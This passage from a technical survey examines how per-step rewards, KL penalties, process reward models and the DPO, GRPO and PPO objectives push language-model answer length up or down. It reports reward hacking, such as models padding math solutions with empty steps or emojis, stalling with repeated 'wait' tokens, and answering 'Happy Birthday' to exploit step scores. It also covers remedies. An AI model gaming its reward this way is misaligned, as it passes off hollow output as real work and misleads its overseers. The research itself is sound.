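a formula that Lamparth and colleagues use in their theoretical examples. With a standard deviation of 20 tokens and b/β at 0.114, the answers would grow by 46 tokens and no more. A normal distribution has no threshold because very long answers are rarer than under a constant stopping rate. If they were more common than that, so that the tail was heavy, any positive slope would be enough to remove the limit.

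Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in one reward model's scores on 16,000 texts by a Llama chat model and found that the scores were close to normally distributed. However, none of the texts was longer than 133 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about very long answers.

A length penalty provides another check, because the researcher knows its exact size. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model for 600 steps with β at 0.02 and subtracted up to 0.08 per token from the reward. At its maximum, this penalty contributes −4 to b/β. If the model had the same chance of stopping after every token and quality did not depend on length, the optimal answer would be about one token long. In the experiment, the mean length fell from 204 tokens to 170. GRPO usually rescales rewards, which makes the ratio uncertain, but even a ratio ten times smaller would predict an average of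 3 tokens. Either very short answers lose much of the quality reward or training stopped far from the optimum, and probably both are true.

### Padding and elaboration

The example assumes that every answer is equally good, so every extra token adds the same reward. But a reward model can give an answer a lower score for repetition. If each token of filler lowers q by d, each one changes the reward by b − d. With b at 0.0046 and d at 0.006, a token of filler lowers the reward by 0.0014, while a token of relevant explanation that doesn't reduce quality still adds 0.0046. This could help explain why picking the longest of eight answers brought so little benefit on two of the three datasets.

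The sample answers in Singhal and colleagues' paper look more like elaboration than padding. One question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. Before training, the model answered only "paper cups and plastic cups", which is wrong. Afterwards it chose iron nails and aluminium nails, and used most of a long paragraph to explain why a magnet would not separate the other three. When asked why adults don't roll out of bed, the model gave one sentence about muscle memory before training. After training, it added discomfort, the risk of injury, personal choice and medical conditions.

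The magnet answer is both longer and better, but much of the bed answer is speculation. The model lengthened both answers by adding points that a reader could see as substantive. The KL penalty encourages this, and the researchers also directly discouraged repeated words when they sampled the answers.

A motionless humanoid collects its full survival bonus, but a language model with a length-biased reward has to keep producing text that the reward model scores well. The average slope of reward against length across a dataset can therefore overstate what the model would gain from filler and understate what it would gain from plausible detail.

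### Shifts that do no harm

A different objection is that tokens are not really steps. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known uses of preference training treat each response as a one-step episode. A constant added to each step then adds the same amount to every response. In their 2023 paper, they call the token-by-token description an artificial restriction that makes it easier to choose one very large action. The person sees nothing until the response is complete, so the model doesn't interact with its environment between tokens.

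The objection is right about the constant, but it does not remove the length slope. In the one-step description, b·n is part of the reward for choosing a particular response, and the optimal policy is the same as before. The incentive to write more is therefore the same whether or not the description treats b as a bonus per step.

In the one-step description, an error in a reward model is harmless if it depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent if they differ only by a function f(x) of the prompt x. Equivalent rewards predict the same preferences, since f(x) cancels when a person compares two answers to one prompt. They also have the same optimal policy, because adding f(x) multiplies the weight of every possible answer by e^(f(x)/β), and this common factor cancels when the weights are scaled to add up to 1.

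Lamparth and colleagues observe that in a one-step problem a potential-based reward is exactly such a shift. This matches the result of Skalse and colleagues for complete episodes, except that their theorem allows comparisons between episodes with different starting states, so the potential must be the same in all starting states. Developers usually compare answers to the same prompt, so the shift can differ between prompts.

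| Added to the reward | Does it change the predicted preferences? | Does it change the optimal policy? |
|---|---|---|
| A constant per step, learned from segments of equal length | No | It can, if episodes vary in length |
| An amount that depends only on the prompt | No | No |
| A constant per token, learned from responses of unequal length | Yes | Yes |

Collecting more comparisons between responses of equal length does not reveal the per-step constant. More comparisons between responses of unequal length help estimate the length slope more precisely, but they won't remove that slope if raters keep preferring longer answers.

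A length slope, like a per-step offset, is harmless when every episode has the same length. If every possible answer to a prompt has the same number of tokens, as when the model must reply with a single letter, b·n depends only on the prompt and cancels.

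## Language-model rewards paid per token or per reasoning step

A preference-trained model usually gets one score, at the end of its answer. Other language systems add up scores for each word or reasoning step, so the same exploits seen in the gridworld can occur in them. In machine translation, these scores are negative, and outputs end too soon. In the training of reasoning models, they are usually positive, and a solution can run to well over a hundred steps.

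### A charge for every word

Neural translation systems of the 2010s scored a translation by adding up the log-probabilities of its words. A log-probability is never above zero, so each word lowers the total. In *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, Murray and Chiang (2018) studied two known faults of these systems: the translations were too short, and they got worse when the system searched more thoroughly for the one with the best score.

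One example is a sentence about British rowers, which the system splits into 12 word pieces. The empty translation scores −10.1. To score higher, the 12 pieces and the stop symbol must average a probability of about 46 per cent, which is hard when a sentence has several good translations. By the third piece, the correct translation scores lower than the empty one. Murray and Chiang attribute this to the model's estimate of the stopping probability. At the first word, the model has to make that probability low enough for the empty translation to score below a full sentence it has not yet written.

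Beam search, the usual method, keeps a fixed number of the best partial translations at each word and discards the rest. The empty translation initially ranked 622nd, so a beam of 10 would discard it, but a beam of 1,000 would keep it and could choose it as the final output. The table shows results for Russian to English. Length is relative to human translations, and BLEU measures overlap with them.

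| Beam size | Length | BLEU | Reward per word, γ | Length with reward | BLEU with reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 24.9 | 0.716 | 0.98 | 26.5 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 23.3 | 0.633 | 0.98 | 26.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.31 | 3.7 | 0.562 | 1.02 | 25.7 |

Without a correction, 37.3 per cent of the outputs at the largest beam were empty. Murray and Chiang's preferred correction adds γ for each word, so a translation of m words scores

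s + γm,

where s is the sum of log-probabilities. At γ = 0.716, a word raises the score if its probability is above 49 per cent. They tuned γ on about 1,000 sentences, raising it when outputs were shorter than the human translations and lowering it when they were longer. The best value ranged from 0.35 to 1.20 across language pairs and beam sizes, so no single constant would have worked everywhere.

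The correction applies while the system searches for an output, not during training, but the arithmetic is the same as for an agent that steps into the pit to avoid further per-step penalties. A weak search had hidden the flaw, just as a weak learning algorithm can fail to find a loophole in a reward.

### The KL penalty as a running cost

The KL penalty is also a sum of log-probabilities. The penalty on a whole response splits into one term per token,

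β·[log π(y_t) − log π_ref(y_t)],

where each probability depends on the text so far. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, and *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) both describe training that applies this penalty at every token. A single term can come out negative, when the policy happens to draw a token that the reference model finds likelier. Averaged over the policy's choices at any position, it can't.

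Unlike a fixed per-step penalty, the KL penalty shortens answers only if the policy must keep departing from the reference model to earn the reward. The reference model in the earlier example stops with probability 0.01 at every token, so its answers average 100 tokens. Suppose any answer written entirely in an unusual style earns a large reward, and the reference model stays in that style with probability 0.99 at each token. The reference model is then less likely to keep to the style throughout a long answer than a short one, so the optimal policy's answers average about 50 tokens, even though the reward doesn't depend on length.

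The penalty also constrains the wording of a response more than the decision to stop. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) describes reasoning as segments of text separated by single-token decisions to continue or stop. A segment of L tokens contributes L penalty terms, while the decision after it contributes one.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that the total penalty depends on how the system divides text into tokens. "2024" may take one to four tokens, and rare words can incur a higher penalty because they split into more pieces. Some systems divide the penalty by the response's length. This would also remove much of the pressure against long answers, since a long answer would be penalized no more than a short one with the same average departure per token.

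*Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning* (2023) notes that if the final reward is discounted, the estimated value of early tokens can mainly reflect the penalties still to come, especially when much of the text remains to be written.

An experiment in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) seems to isolate the effect of the KL penalty. On unsolvable problems, every response received zero reward, so the penalty was the only influence on training, and the minimum response length collapsed. The exact objective does not predict this, because when every reward is zero, the best policy is the reference model, with its usual response lengths. The collapse may therefore come from the way training estimates the penalty. A fall in the minimum length is also weak evidence about the average.

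### A score for every reasoning step

A process reward model scores each step in a chain of reasoning, usually with the estimated probability that the step is correct. These scores lie between 0 and 1, so a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that adds them up gives the model a survival bonus for taking more steps. If each acceptable step scores 0.8, a five-step solution receives a total reward of 4, and one with twenty trivial steps receives 16.

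The scores also tend to be high, which *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) attributes partly to the training data. Even a failed solution often begins with several correct steps, so correct labels can outnumber incorrect ones, and the reward model learns to score plausible mistakes too highly. The balance of labels thus unintentionally helps determine the size of the per-step bonus.

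*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested summed step scores as a reward for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, using school competition mathematics. A correct final answer earned 5, and each step earned its score. At 0.8 per step, seven extra steps would earn 5.6, more than the reward for a correct answer.

The model increased its return by adding steps that did no useful work. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Find known numbers", which scored 0.97, without doing what they described. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji. The return, which is the sum of the step scores, reached 146.42. Since no step can score above 1, the model must have written at least 147 steps.

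The reward model gave the worst filler, "Step nothing", a score of only 0.13, but that is still more than the zero the language model would get for stopping. Subtracting 0.5 from every step's score would make that step's reward negative and leave "Understand pattern" with 0.48. Subtracting a constant can therefore correct for obvious filler, but not for empty steps that the reward model scores highly.

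Agents that use web browsers can exploit step rewards in the same way. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, warns that an agent rewarded for each web action keeps filling in form fields and never submits the form. Rewarding steps only when the whole task succeeds removes that incentive, but then a new agent that fails every task gets no reward to learn from. The guide recommends always rewarding safe and well-formed actions, rewarding progress only when a check of the page's state confirms it, and making efficiency rewards depend on success.

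### Capping and differencing

Gao and colleagues tested two familiar remedies for padding on correct solutions to which they had added nonsense steps, copies of a middle step or copies of the final sentence. Under a penalty on steps, enough padding of any of the three kinds still raised a solution's score above the original's. Dividing the summed reward by the number of steps failed when the final sentence was repeated. Averaging caps the reward, but padding can still raise the average. If five steps average 0.8 and the model adds fifteen copies of a sentence that scores 0.95, the average rises to 0.91.

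Gao and colleagues' first repair, clipping, subtracts a threshold η from each score and caps the result at zero:

reward for a step = min(score − η, 0).

With η at 0.7, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0, and one that scores 0.13 gets −0.57. Because no step gets a positive reward, extra steps can never raise the return. Subtracting η is a negative per-step offset, and capping scores at η removes the positive reward that an offset alone would still give to empty steps scoring above η.

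The second repair uses differences. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the scores after each step, step k earns p_k − p_(k+1). The last step earns no process reward, and the one before it keeps its own score. For a solution of K steps, the sum is

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + p_(K−1) = p₁.

Every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, so only the first step's score remains, and the total is at most 1 regardless of the number of steps. The potentials in safe reward shaping cancel in the same way, but what remains after they cancel depends only on the starting state, whereas the model can influence the first step's score.

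The rewards from any later step onward add up to that step's score, so the algorithm credits a step for its quality, not for how many steps follow it. A slight incentive to delay finishing may remain, because the final step, unlike the others, gets no credit for its score. Clipping the scores before taking differences removes this incentive.

| Reward during training | Accuracy on the MATH benchmark (%) |
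|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer only | 30.6 |
| Correct answer + summed step scores, after one pass | 11.2 |
| Correct answer + normalised step scores, after five passes | 12.4 |
| Correct answer + clipping | 30.3 |
| Correct answer + differences | 30.7 |
| Correct answer + clipping and differences | 31.4 |

The repairs clearly prevented the collapse, but they improved little on the correct-answer reward alone. Across six models, the combination usually beat that reward by less than one percentage point, and on one model it did slightly worse.

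*Promoting Efficient Reasoning with Verifiable Stepwise Reward* (2025) takes differences in the opposite direction, which rewards improvement. After each step, it estimates how often the model would reach the right answer from there. These estimates are never negative, so using them directly as rewards could not penalise a useless step. If the estimates are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, the changes are 0.3, 0, 0 and 0.4, so the two steps that bring no improvement receive no reward. The changes total 0.7, which is the last estimate minus the first.

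Most changes were zero, which left the model with little to learn from. The method therefore rewards a step with part of any large change that follows within a few steps. This may reopen the loophole a little, because several idle steps before a large change could each be rewarded for it.

*Learning to Present* (2026), on agents that make slides, likewise rewards the change in a quality score after each action and cites the guarantee for potential-based shaping. It adds a separate reward for the action itself, which the guarantee does not cover.

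### Paying for the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, replace the sum with the minimum, so that a solution is worth only as much as its worst step. Five steps at 0.8 earn 0.8, and so do twenty. In practice, they multiply each step's score r_i by a weight,

e^(−r_i/T) / Σ_j e^(−r_j/T),

and then add up the results as usual. At a small T, nearly all the weight falls on the lowest score.

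One of their training examples shows how summing scores goes wrong when they can be negative. A response had three planning steps followed by six steps of attempted solution, some of them mistaken. All nine scores added up to 2.54, but the first three added up to 2.71, so the model would have scored higher by stopping after the planning. Models trained on the sum learned to do roughly that. For example, one response listed seven steps for simplifying a trigonometric expression but never put in the numbers. When the minimum score was used instead of the sum, all nine steps in the first example became less likely, most of all the first mistaken one.

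Training on the sum of the step rewards collapsed by training step 25. At training step 80, the model averaged about 30 per cent on five mathematics benchmarks, down from 39.5 before training. When training used the minimum step reward and no answer key, the best version reached 49.3 per cent, about the same as the 48.3 from training on correct answers. Adding answers for a tenth of the problems raised the average to 53.3.

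*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of the incentive to pad solutions by having the reward model assess each step but basing the reward only on its final assessment of the whole solution. The best policy trained this way averaged 47.4 per cent on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9 per cent for training on correct answers. The paper also tests a reward that gives 40 per cent of the weight to the share of correct steps. Padding a solution with correct steps could raise that share, since one mistake among five steps gives 0.8 and one among twenty gives 0.95.

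### Too few steps

Models can also exploit the minimum step reward, because removing a step never lowers it. Cheng and colleagues found that models trained on process rewards alone eventually answered with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. In the main experiment, this began at training step 270. The reward model scored each step using only the text before it, so the score could not reflect that no solution would follow. Providing correct answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent this.

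A different error produced solutions with exactly one step. Learning algorithms usually subtract a baseline from the reward, so a response counts as good only if it beats the average. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward of the other responses from every step, which acted as a negative per-step offset. If two responses each total 0.8 and the baseline is 0.1, a five-step response keeps 0.3 and a one-step response keeps 0.7.

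However, the policy stopped writing the blank lines that the reward model used to identify steps, so it produced one very long step rather than less text. Unlike a simulated walker, which can't change how long a time step lasts, a language model often determines where its own steps begin and end. A per-step offset can therefore change the layout of a text without a corresponding change in its length.

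A length penalty, rather than the process reward, can be the main cause of a low step count. *ExpRL* (2026) found that training on step scores left many responses with one marked step or none. The number of steps stayed varied when the researchers trained a related model without the limit-based length penalty, so they concluded that the penalty was mainly responsible.

*Unlocking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning via Process Reward Model* (2025) found that step scores led to shorter responses with fewer steps on problems that combine text and images. The researchers tried adding the average step score to the reward for a correct answer, and tried rewarding each step separately. Both methods were less accurate than rewarding correct answers alone.

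They attribute the shrinking to the reward model's training labels. Steps after a first mistake rarely lead to a right answer, so the reward model learned to give late steps low scores. If five steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, the average is 0.7, but stopping after the first two raises it to 0.85, even though every score is positive. Their solution uses the step scores only to detect a sharp relative drop between neighbouring steps, and reduces the reward for a correct answer when there is one.

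### Longer steps and higher scores

Limiting the reward for extra steps does not stop a model from making each step longer. *CoLD* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lengthened reasoning steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having a language model rewrite them more wordily. Reward models that score individual steps consistently gave the longer versions higher scores, the same length bias found in reward models that score whole responses.

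Zheng and colleagues then used a process reward model to select the best of 16 solutions by Llama-3-70B-Instruct, ranking solutions by their lowest-scoring step. To correct the scores, they trained a second network to predict the part that comes from wordiness, then subtracted that part and a small amount per token.

| Scoring method | MATH500 accuracy (%) | Average length | GSM-Plus accuracy (%) | Average length |
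|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 44.8 | 556 | 71.0 | 325 |
| Penalty per token only | 44.8 | 495 | 71.5 | 300 |
| Full correction | 49.2 | 313 | 73.8 | 203 |

The uncorrected model's choices were longer and less often correct, even though taking the minimum had removed any reward for the number of steps. The simple penalty shortened the choices but barely improved accuracy, so the bias was not just a constant value per token. When Zheng and colleagues used the corrected scores to train a small mathematics model, its accuracy rose and its outputs got shorter.

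A general-purpose model in the same role can have the opposite bias, against long steps. *LUCID* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini's ratings of reasoning steps with their true correctness. The model underestimated how often steps were correct by 7 to 10 percentage points for steps of up to 200 characters, and by about 30 points for longer ones. Long steps also tend to come late in a solution, where the model's ratings were too low regardless of length, so length does not explain the whole gap.

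Even a reward with no length bias could fail in other ways. In *Reward Under Attack* (2026), policies trained against process reward models on competition problems earned scores above 0.9 but solved fewer than 4 per cent of the problems. The paper attributes 43 per cent of the gain in reward to stylistic shortcuts.

### Reasoning that stalls

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues use the term "stalling tokens" for repeated thoughts and useless self-corrections that look like deep thinking and keep the score high. Other studies have measured this behaviour, but most don't show that a reward caused it.

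*Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) examined 6,023 responses by reasoning models and found an average of 106 words such as "wait" and "but" per response, 37 per cent of which were "wait". The paper argues that these words are often unnecessary and can trap a model in endless reflection. *HybridThinker* (2026) describes a model that worked out a $6 saving in five steps, spent the next twenty on an irrelevant question about who took which rides, and then returned to $6. It attributes this to a shortcut learned in training, relying on written thoughts instead of a compressed memory, and not to a reward for length.

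*Know When to Stop* (2026) found that Nemotron-4B's responses to hard problems fell into two groups. Those under 2,000 tokens were right 88 per cent of the time, and those between 10,000 and 25,000 tokens were right 0.6 per cent of the time. Stalling may have prevented some correct answers, but a model also tends to produce longer responses when it can't solve a problem, so the difference in accuracy doesn't measure how much harm stalling did.

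In Gao and colleagues' experiment, each filler step earned some reward. When only the final answer counts, a passage that makes no progress earns nothing by itself, but training can still reinforce it if the whole response is rewarded. Cheng and colleagues saw this in a run that combined the minimum of the step scores with a check of the final answer. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive responses began to pass the check. By step 365, accuracy had collapsed, and responses soon reached the length limit. Withholding the reward from repetitive responses helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in near-synonyms that the repetition detector missed.

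## Length growth caused by the training objective

A model can learn to write longer responses even when its reward does not change with length and adds nothing per step. The training algorithm converts rewards into changes in token probabilities, and that conversion can itself favour long responses. This can happen in DPO, GRPO and PPO, through a different mechanism in each.

### Adding up tokens in DPO

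DPO's implicit reward, the log-ratio that stands in for a reward model's score, is a sum over tokens, like the KL penalty:

r(y) = β·Σ_t log[π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)].

Suppose two equally good answers have 100 and 300 tokens, and training has made every token in both 5 per cent more likely than under the reference model. At β = 0.1, their implicit rewards are 0.49 and 1.46, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer answer a 73 per cent chance of being preferred.

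Summing over tokens does not bias DPO's ideal solution toward longer answers. At the optimum, r(y) equals the reward implied by the comparisons, minus a constant that depends only on the prompt. Two equally good answers to the same prompt therefore have the same total, and the longer one has a smaller average per token. Real training never reaches this optimum, and any effect of the sum on length must arise before that point.

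Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how much DPO lengthens answers. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's collection of assistant dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. The preferred responses were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (79.6 vs. 75.7 tokens for the dialogues and 37.9 vs. 35.2 for the summaries). But the trained models' answers averaged about twice the length of those in the data, and were longest at the smallest β.

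Their correction subtracts α per token from the reward that the policy maximises. Carried through DPO's derivation, this changes the predicted chance that the preferred response wins to

logistic(r(y_w) − r(y_l) + α(n_w − n_l)),

where w marks the winner and l the loser. With α at 0.01, a winner that is 50 tokens longer than the loser starts training with a predicted chance of 62 per cent, because the formula already attributes part of its victory to length. A winner that is 50 tokens shorter starts at 38 per cent, so the model learns more from that pair.

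The regularised models could depart further from the reference model without producing longer answers. At the same average length as standard DPO with a β of 0.5, they improved the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, by nearly 20 per cent on dialogues and nearly 15 per cent on summaries. On the dialogues, standard DPO almost doubled the length of its answers within the first tenth of a pass over the data. Its win rate peaked at that point, while the regularised model kept improving for two passes. Length seems to be an easy feature to learn first, which is consistent with the small KL divergence needed to double it.

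Park and colleagues also found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the responses in the dataset, but length explained 30 to 46 per cent of its variance on the policy's own answers. They interpret this as a failure outside the training data. However, some of the correlation is automatic, because the implicit reward, like the KL penalty, is a sum that tends to rise with length on the policy's own text, even if the policy has no preference for long answers.

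### Counting the same number of tokens

Because the preferred responses in those datasets were slightly longer, the growth could have come from the data, the sum or both. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, tried to isolate the effect of the sum. Their method, SamPO, uses the same number of tokens from both responses. If the preferred response has 300 tokens and the rejected one has 100, SamPO picks 100 tokens at random from the preferred response and adds up only their log-ratios.

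The experiment used two sets of 27,000 comparisons from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The preferred response was always longer in one set and always shorter in the other. The table gives a 13-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks after training on each set.

| Comparisons used | DPO (%) | SamPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Winner always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Winner always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
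| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

Both methods used the same comparisons, so the collapse in the second row must come mostly from the sum. Lu and colleagues argue that DPO overestimates the reward of long winners and therefore learns too much from them. A long winner does contribute more token terms to each update, but DPO also makes smaller updates once the winner has a large lead, which works against that effect.

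The effect on output length was smaller. The same model averaged 262 tokens before preference training, 372 after DPO and 339 after SamPO, so SamPO's equal counting of tokens removed less than a third of the growth. A Llama 3 model that had already had preference training stayed at about 421 tokens under DPO.

*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024) drops the reference model and uses β times the mean log-probability per token as the reward. If it used the sum instead of the mean, each extra token would lower the reward, as in the translation systems. Whenever the preferred response was longer, training would have to raise its tokens' probabilities enough to offset this.

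Removing the division by response length from SimPO led to long, repetitive answers. It also reduced the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if answers were equally long, from 21.5 to 11.9 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The rank correlation between a response's length and its average log-probability was 0.82 without the division, 0.34 with it and 0.59 for DPO. Meng and colleagues suggest that DPO's reference model partly offsets the length effect because it also assigns low probabilities to long responses. They also found that DPO's answers were about as long as SimPO's, so this correlation is a poor predictor of how much a model will write.

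Averaging can make answers too short. When Lu and colleagues trained Pythia on the Anthropic dialogues, DPO's answers averaged 250 tokens, SamPO's 113 and SimPO's fewer than 15. One SimPO answer was "Sure!" where the preferred response offered to provide links. In 79 per cent of comparisons, GPT-4 still preferred SimPO's answers to those of the starting model.

Dividing by length also changes which policy is optimal. If the average log-ratio has to match a given reward, the total grows in proportion to length, so the policy can depart further from the reference model in long answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) notes that the division in effect weakens β. Even with β raised to 2.0 to compensate, the division significantly lowered the method's scores on two chat benchmarks. Meng and colleagues suspect that one of them, Arena-Hard, favours long answers,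 so shorter outputs may explain some of the drop.

Developers still use length-normalised DPO. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes the method as producing more concise answers and more stable training. *Limite 1B* (2026), a report on a small language model, uses it, with β set to 5, to stop the reward gap from growing with the number of tokens.

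The other two corrections did less well when *BA-DPO* (2026) tested them on real annotators' preferences, training models of 0.5 and 8 billion parameters on the MultiPref dataset. The regulariser of Park and colleagues removed 77 to 89 per cent of DPO's length increase, but the models then favoured the shorter response in the pairs where length mattered. SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's. Equal counting can't remove a preference for length in the annotators' choices, and that preference probably dominated in these data.

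### Dividing by length in GRPO

GRPO, the algorithm behind many reasoning models, turns the reward R_i of each answer in a group into an advantage:

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

An answer's advantage sets how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of its tokens. If two of eight answers are correct and a correct answer earns 1, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58.

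The original loss averages over the tokens of each answer and then over the answers, so it divides each answer's advantage by its length. A wrong answer with an advantage of −1 receives a push of −0.01 per token if it has 100 tokens, but only −0.001 if it has 1,000. The loss therefore discourages long wrong answers less than short ones, and it encourages short correct answers more than long ones.

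Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, identified this bias and found the same division in the PPO code of all five open-source projects they examined, although it is not in PPO's formula. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where every sequence has the same length and the division is harmless.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant instead of the answer's length. It also stops dividing by the group's standard deviation, which had given extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with both versions, using a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, and no KL penalty.

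Answers at first grew longer under both GRPO and Dr. GRPO as the reward rose. When the reward's growth slowed, answers kept getting longer only under GRPO. On five test benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter and kept accuracy about the same. A Llama model with extra mathematical pretraining showed a similar difference in length. Dr. GRPO removes two divisions at once, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of the length division alone, but removing that division should shorten wrong answers, as happened here.

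Other studies also link the growth to training on failures. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a simpler method, which trains on selected responses, produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect answers than when it used only correct ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) explains that GRPO's division should favour short responses when training uses only successes and long ones when it uses only failures.

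In ordinary GRPO training, the two pressures partly cancel because the advantages in each group add up to zero. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore concludes that the bias usually has little effect in GRPO, but reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a variant that limits updates for whole responses instead of single tokens. GSPO discards many more tokens from each update, which can upset the balance between the two pressures.

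### The last tokens in PPO

*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* objects that the account of GRPO considers only the division, although the sum being divided also grows with length. But it agrees about the direction of the effect and makes a similar claim about PPO.

PPO trains a second network, the value network, to predict the final reward from each partial response. If the reward differs from the prediction, a token k places before the last token receives λ^k of the difference, where λ is a setting, commonly 0.95. At that value, the last token receives all of the difference, a token 20 places earlier receives 36 per cent, and one 100 places earlier receives less than 1 per cent.

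If R is the final reward minus the last prediction, and the predictions change little before the end, the average loss of a long response of T tokens is roughly proportional to

−R / [T(1 − λ)].

With R at −0.5 and λ at 0.95, the main term of the loss is 0.1 for a response of 100 tokens and 0.01 for one of 1,000. Training minimises the loss, so the paper concludes that PPO favours longer responses after failures and shorter ones after successes. At λ = 1 the main term is −R, which does not depend on length, but errors in the value network's predictions have a much larger effect.

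A lower loss on long responses does not by itself show which way an update moves the policy. The policy from the earlier example, which stops with probability 0.01 at every token, is a more direct check. Its answers contain, on average, one decision to stop and 99 to continue. If every token receives the same negative push, the effects on the stopping probability cancel. At λ = 0.95, the stopping token still receives the full push, but the 99 others together receive only about 16 times as much. A failure therefore makes stopping less likely, and a success makes it more likely. This supports the paper's conclusion, even for a loss that is not divided by length.

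The pressure disappears once the value network predicts a failure correctly, because R is then zero. The paper argues that a penalty on rapid changes in the value network keeps its predictions too close to zero, so R keeps the sign of the reward.

The main experiment trained a small reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved, so every response received the same reward, −0.5. Responses grew longer during training, and the loss fell as they did. Because the reward was constant, neither a reward for length nor an improvement in accuracy can explain the growth. But four problems and one model are a narrow basis for a general claim about reasoning models.

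When the researchers instead trained on problems that the model sometimes solved, accuracy rose and responses got shorter. A further round of PPO on eight problems cut the average length from 6,848 tokens to 3,119 across four benchmarks, while average accuracy rose from 57.0 to 58.4 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly on all three mathematics benchmarks, but a large gain on multiple-choice science questions raised the average.

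Setting λ below 1 is not always enough to produce long reasoning. *On the Emergence of Thinking in LLMs I* (2025) also used PPO with λ at 0.95 and no discounting. Without an extra reward for length, long reasoning appeared only in some settings. The researchers blame the failures on the KL penalty, which adds up over a long response.

### Postponing a penalty

Discounting also gives classical agents an incentive to delay failure. For a pole-balancing agent that receives −1 when the pole falls, with γ = 0.99, the penalty counts as −0.90 after 10 steps and −0.37 after 100. A final reward of +1 shrinks in the same way, so an agent that is likely to succeed does better by finishing quickly.

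PPO's λ and GRPO's division by response length produce the same pattern without changing the return. PPO's λ distributes the reward unevenly over tokens, and GRPO's division gives longer responses less weight per token. A per-step offset does change the return, by an amount that depends on length but not on success.

| Source of the effect | Length favoured after success | Length favoured after failure | Changes the return? |
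|---|---|---|---|
| Positive per-step offset | Longer | Longer | Yes |
| Discounted final reward | Shorter | Longer | Yes |
| PPO with λ below 1 | Shorter | Longer | No |
| GRPO's division by length | Shorter | Longer | No |

Subtracting a constant from every step's reward cancels an offset, but no such constant would cancel an effect that shortens successes and lengthens failures.

With PPO, even a constant added once per response can affect training. Changing the rewards for right and wrong answers from 1 and 0 to 0 and −1 leaves the best policy unchanged. But if the value network starts near zero, then early in training the first scheme encourages stopping after successes and the second encourages continuing after failures. GRPO avoids this problem because it subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant.

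### Useful and useless reasoning

The rival explanation is that responses grow longer because the model's reasoning improves. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning without example solutions, wrote steadily longer responses as it improved, and many researchers took this as a sign that it was learning to check its own work. Liu and colleagues found that its base model already produced self-correction phrases. The trained model used them more often, but responses containing them were not necessarily more accurate.

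Training can also teach a model to produce reasoning that is useful but wasteful, because a reward for correct answers alone does not penalize extra tokens. If 1,000 more tokens raise the chance of success by a tenth of a percentage point, training can favour the longer answer even when the algorithm has no flaw. The results in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* are consistent with this kind of growth, since answers still lengthened as the reward rose after the correction.

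Comparing long and short responses does not show whether length causes errors, because a model may write more when it is stuck. *Re²* (2026) sampled 128 responses per problem and found that longer ones were less often correct, even on the same problem. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) sorted DeepSeek-R1's responses to a set of mathematics problems into ten groups by length. Accuracy peaked at 93.3 per cent in the third and fourth shortest groups and fell to 44.4 per cent in the longest. For Qwen3-30B-Thinking, accuracy was still 84.4 per cent in the longest group, a few points below that model's peak.

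Problems that a model already solves every time are more informative, because longer reasoning can't raise accuracy on them. On these problems, every answer in a group has an advantage of zero, so the reward gives GRPO no signal. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) found that responses to them still got longer, both after training on example solutions and after reinforcement learning. Habits learned on other problems must have carried over. The use of words associated with reasoning increased more on hard problems, where they may have helped.

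Some tasks need little reasoning. *LORE* (2025) trained a model to judge whether products match a shopper's search. The model's responses got shorter during reinforcement learning as its performance improved, so this kind of training doesn't necessarily lengthen reasoning.

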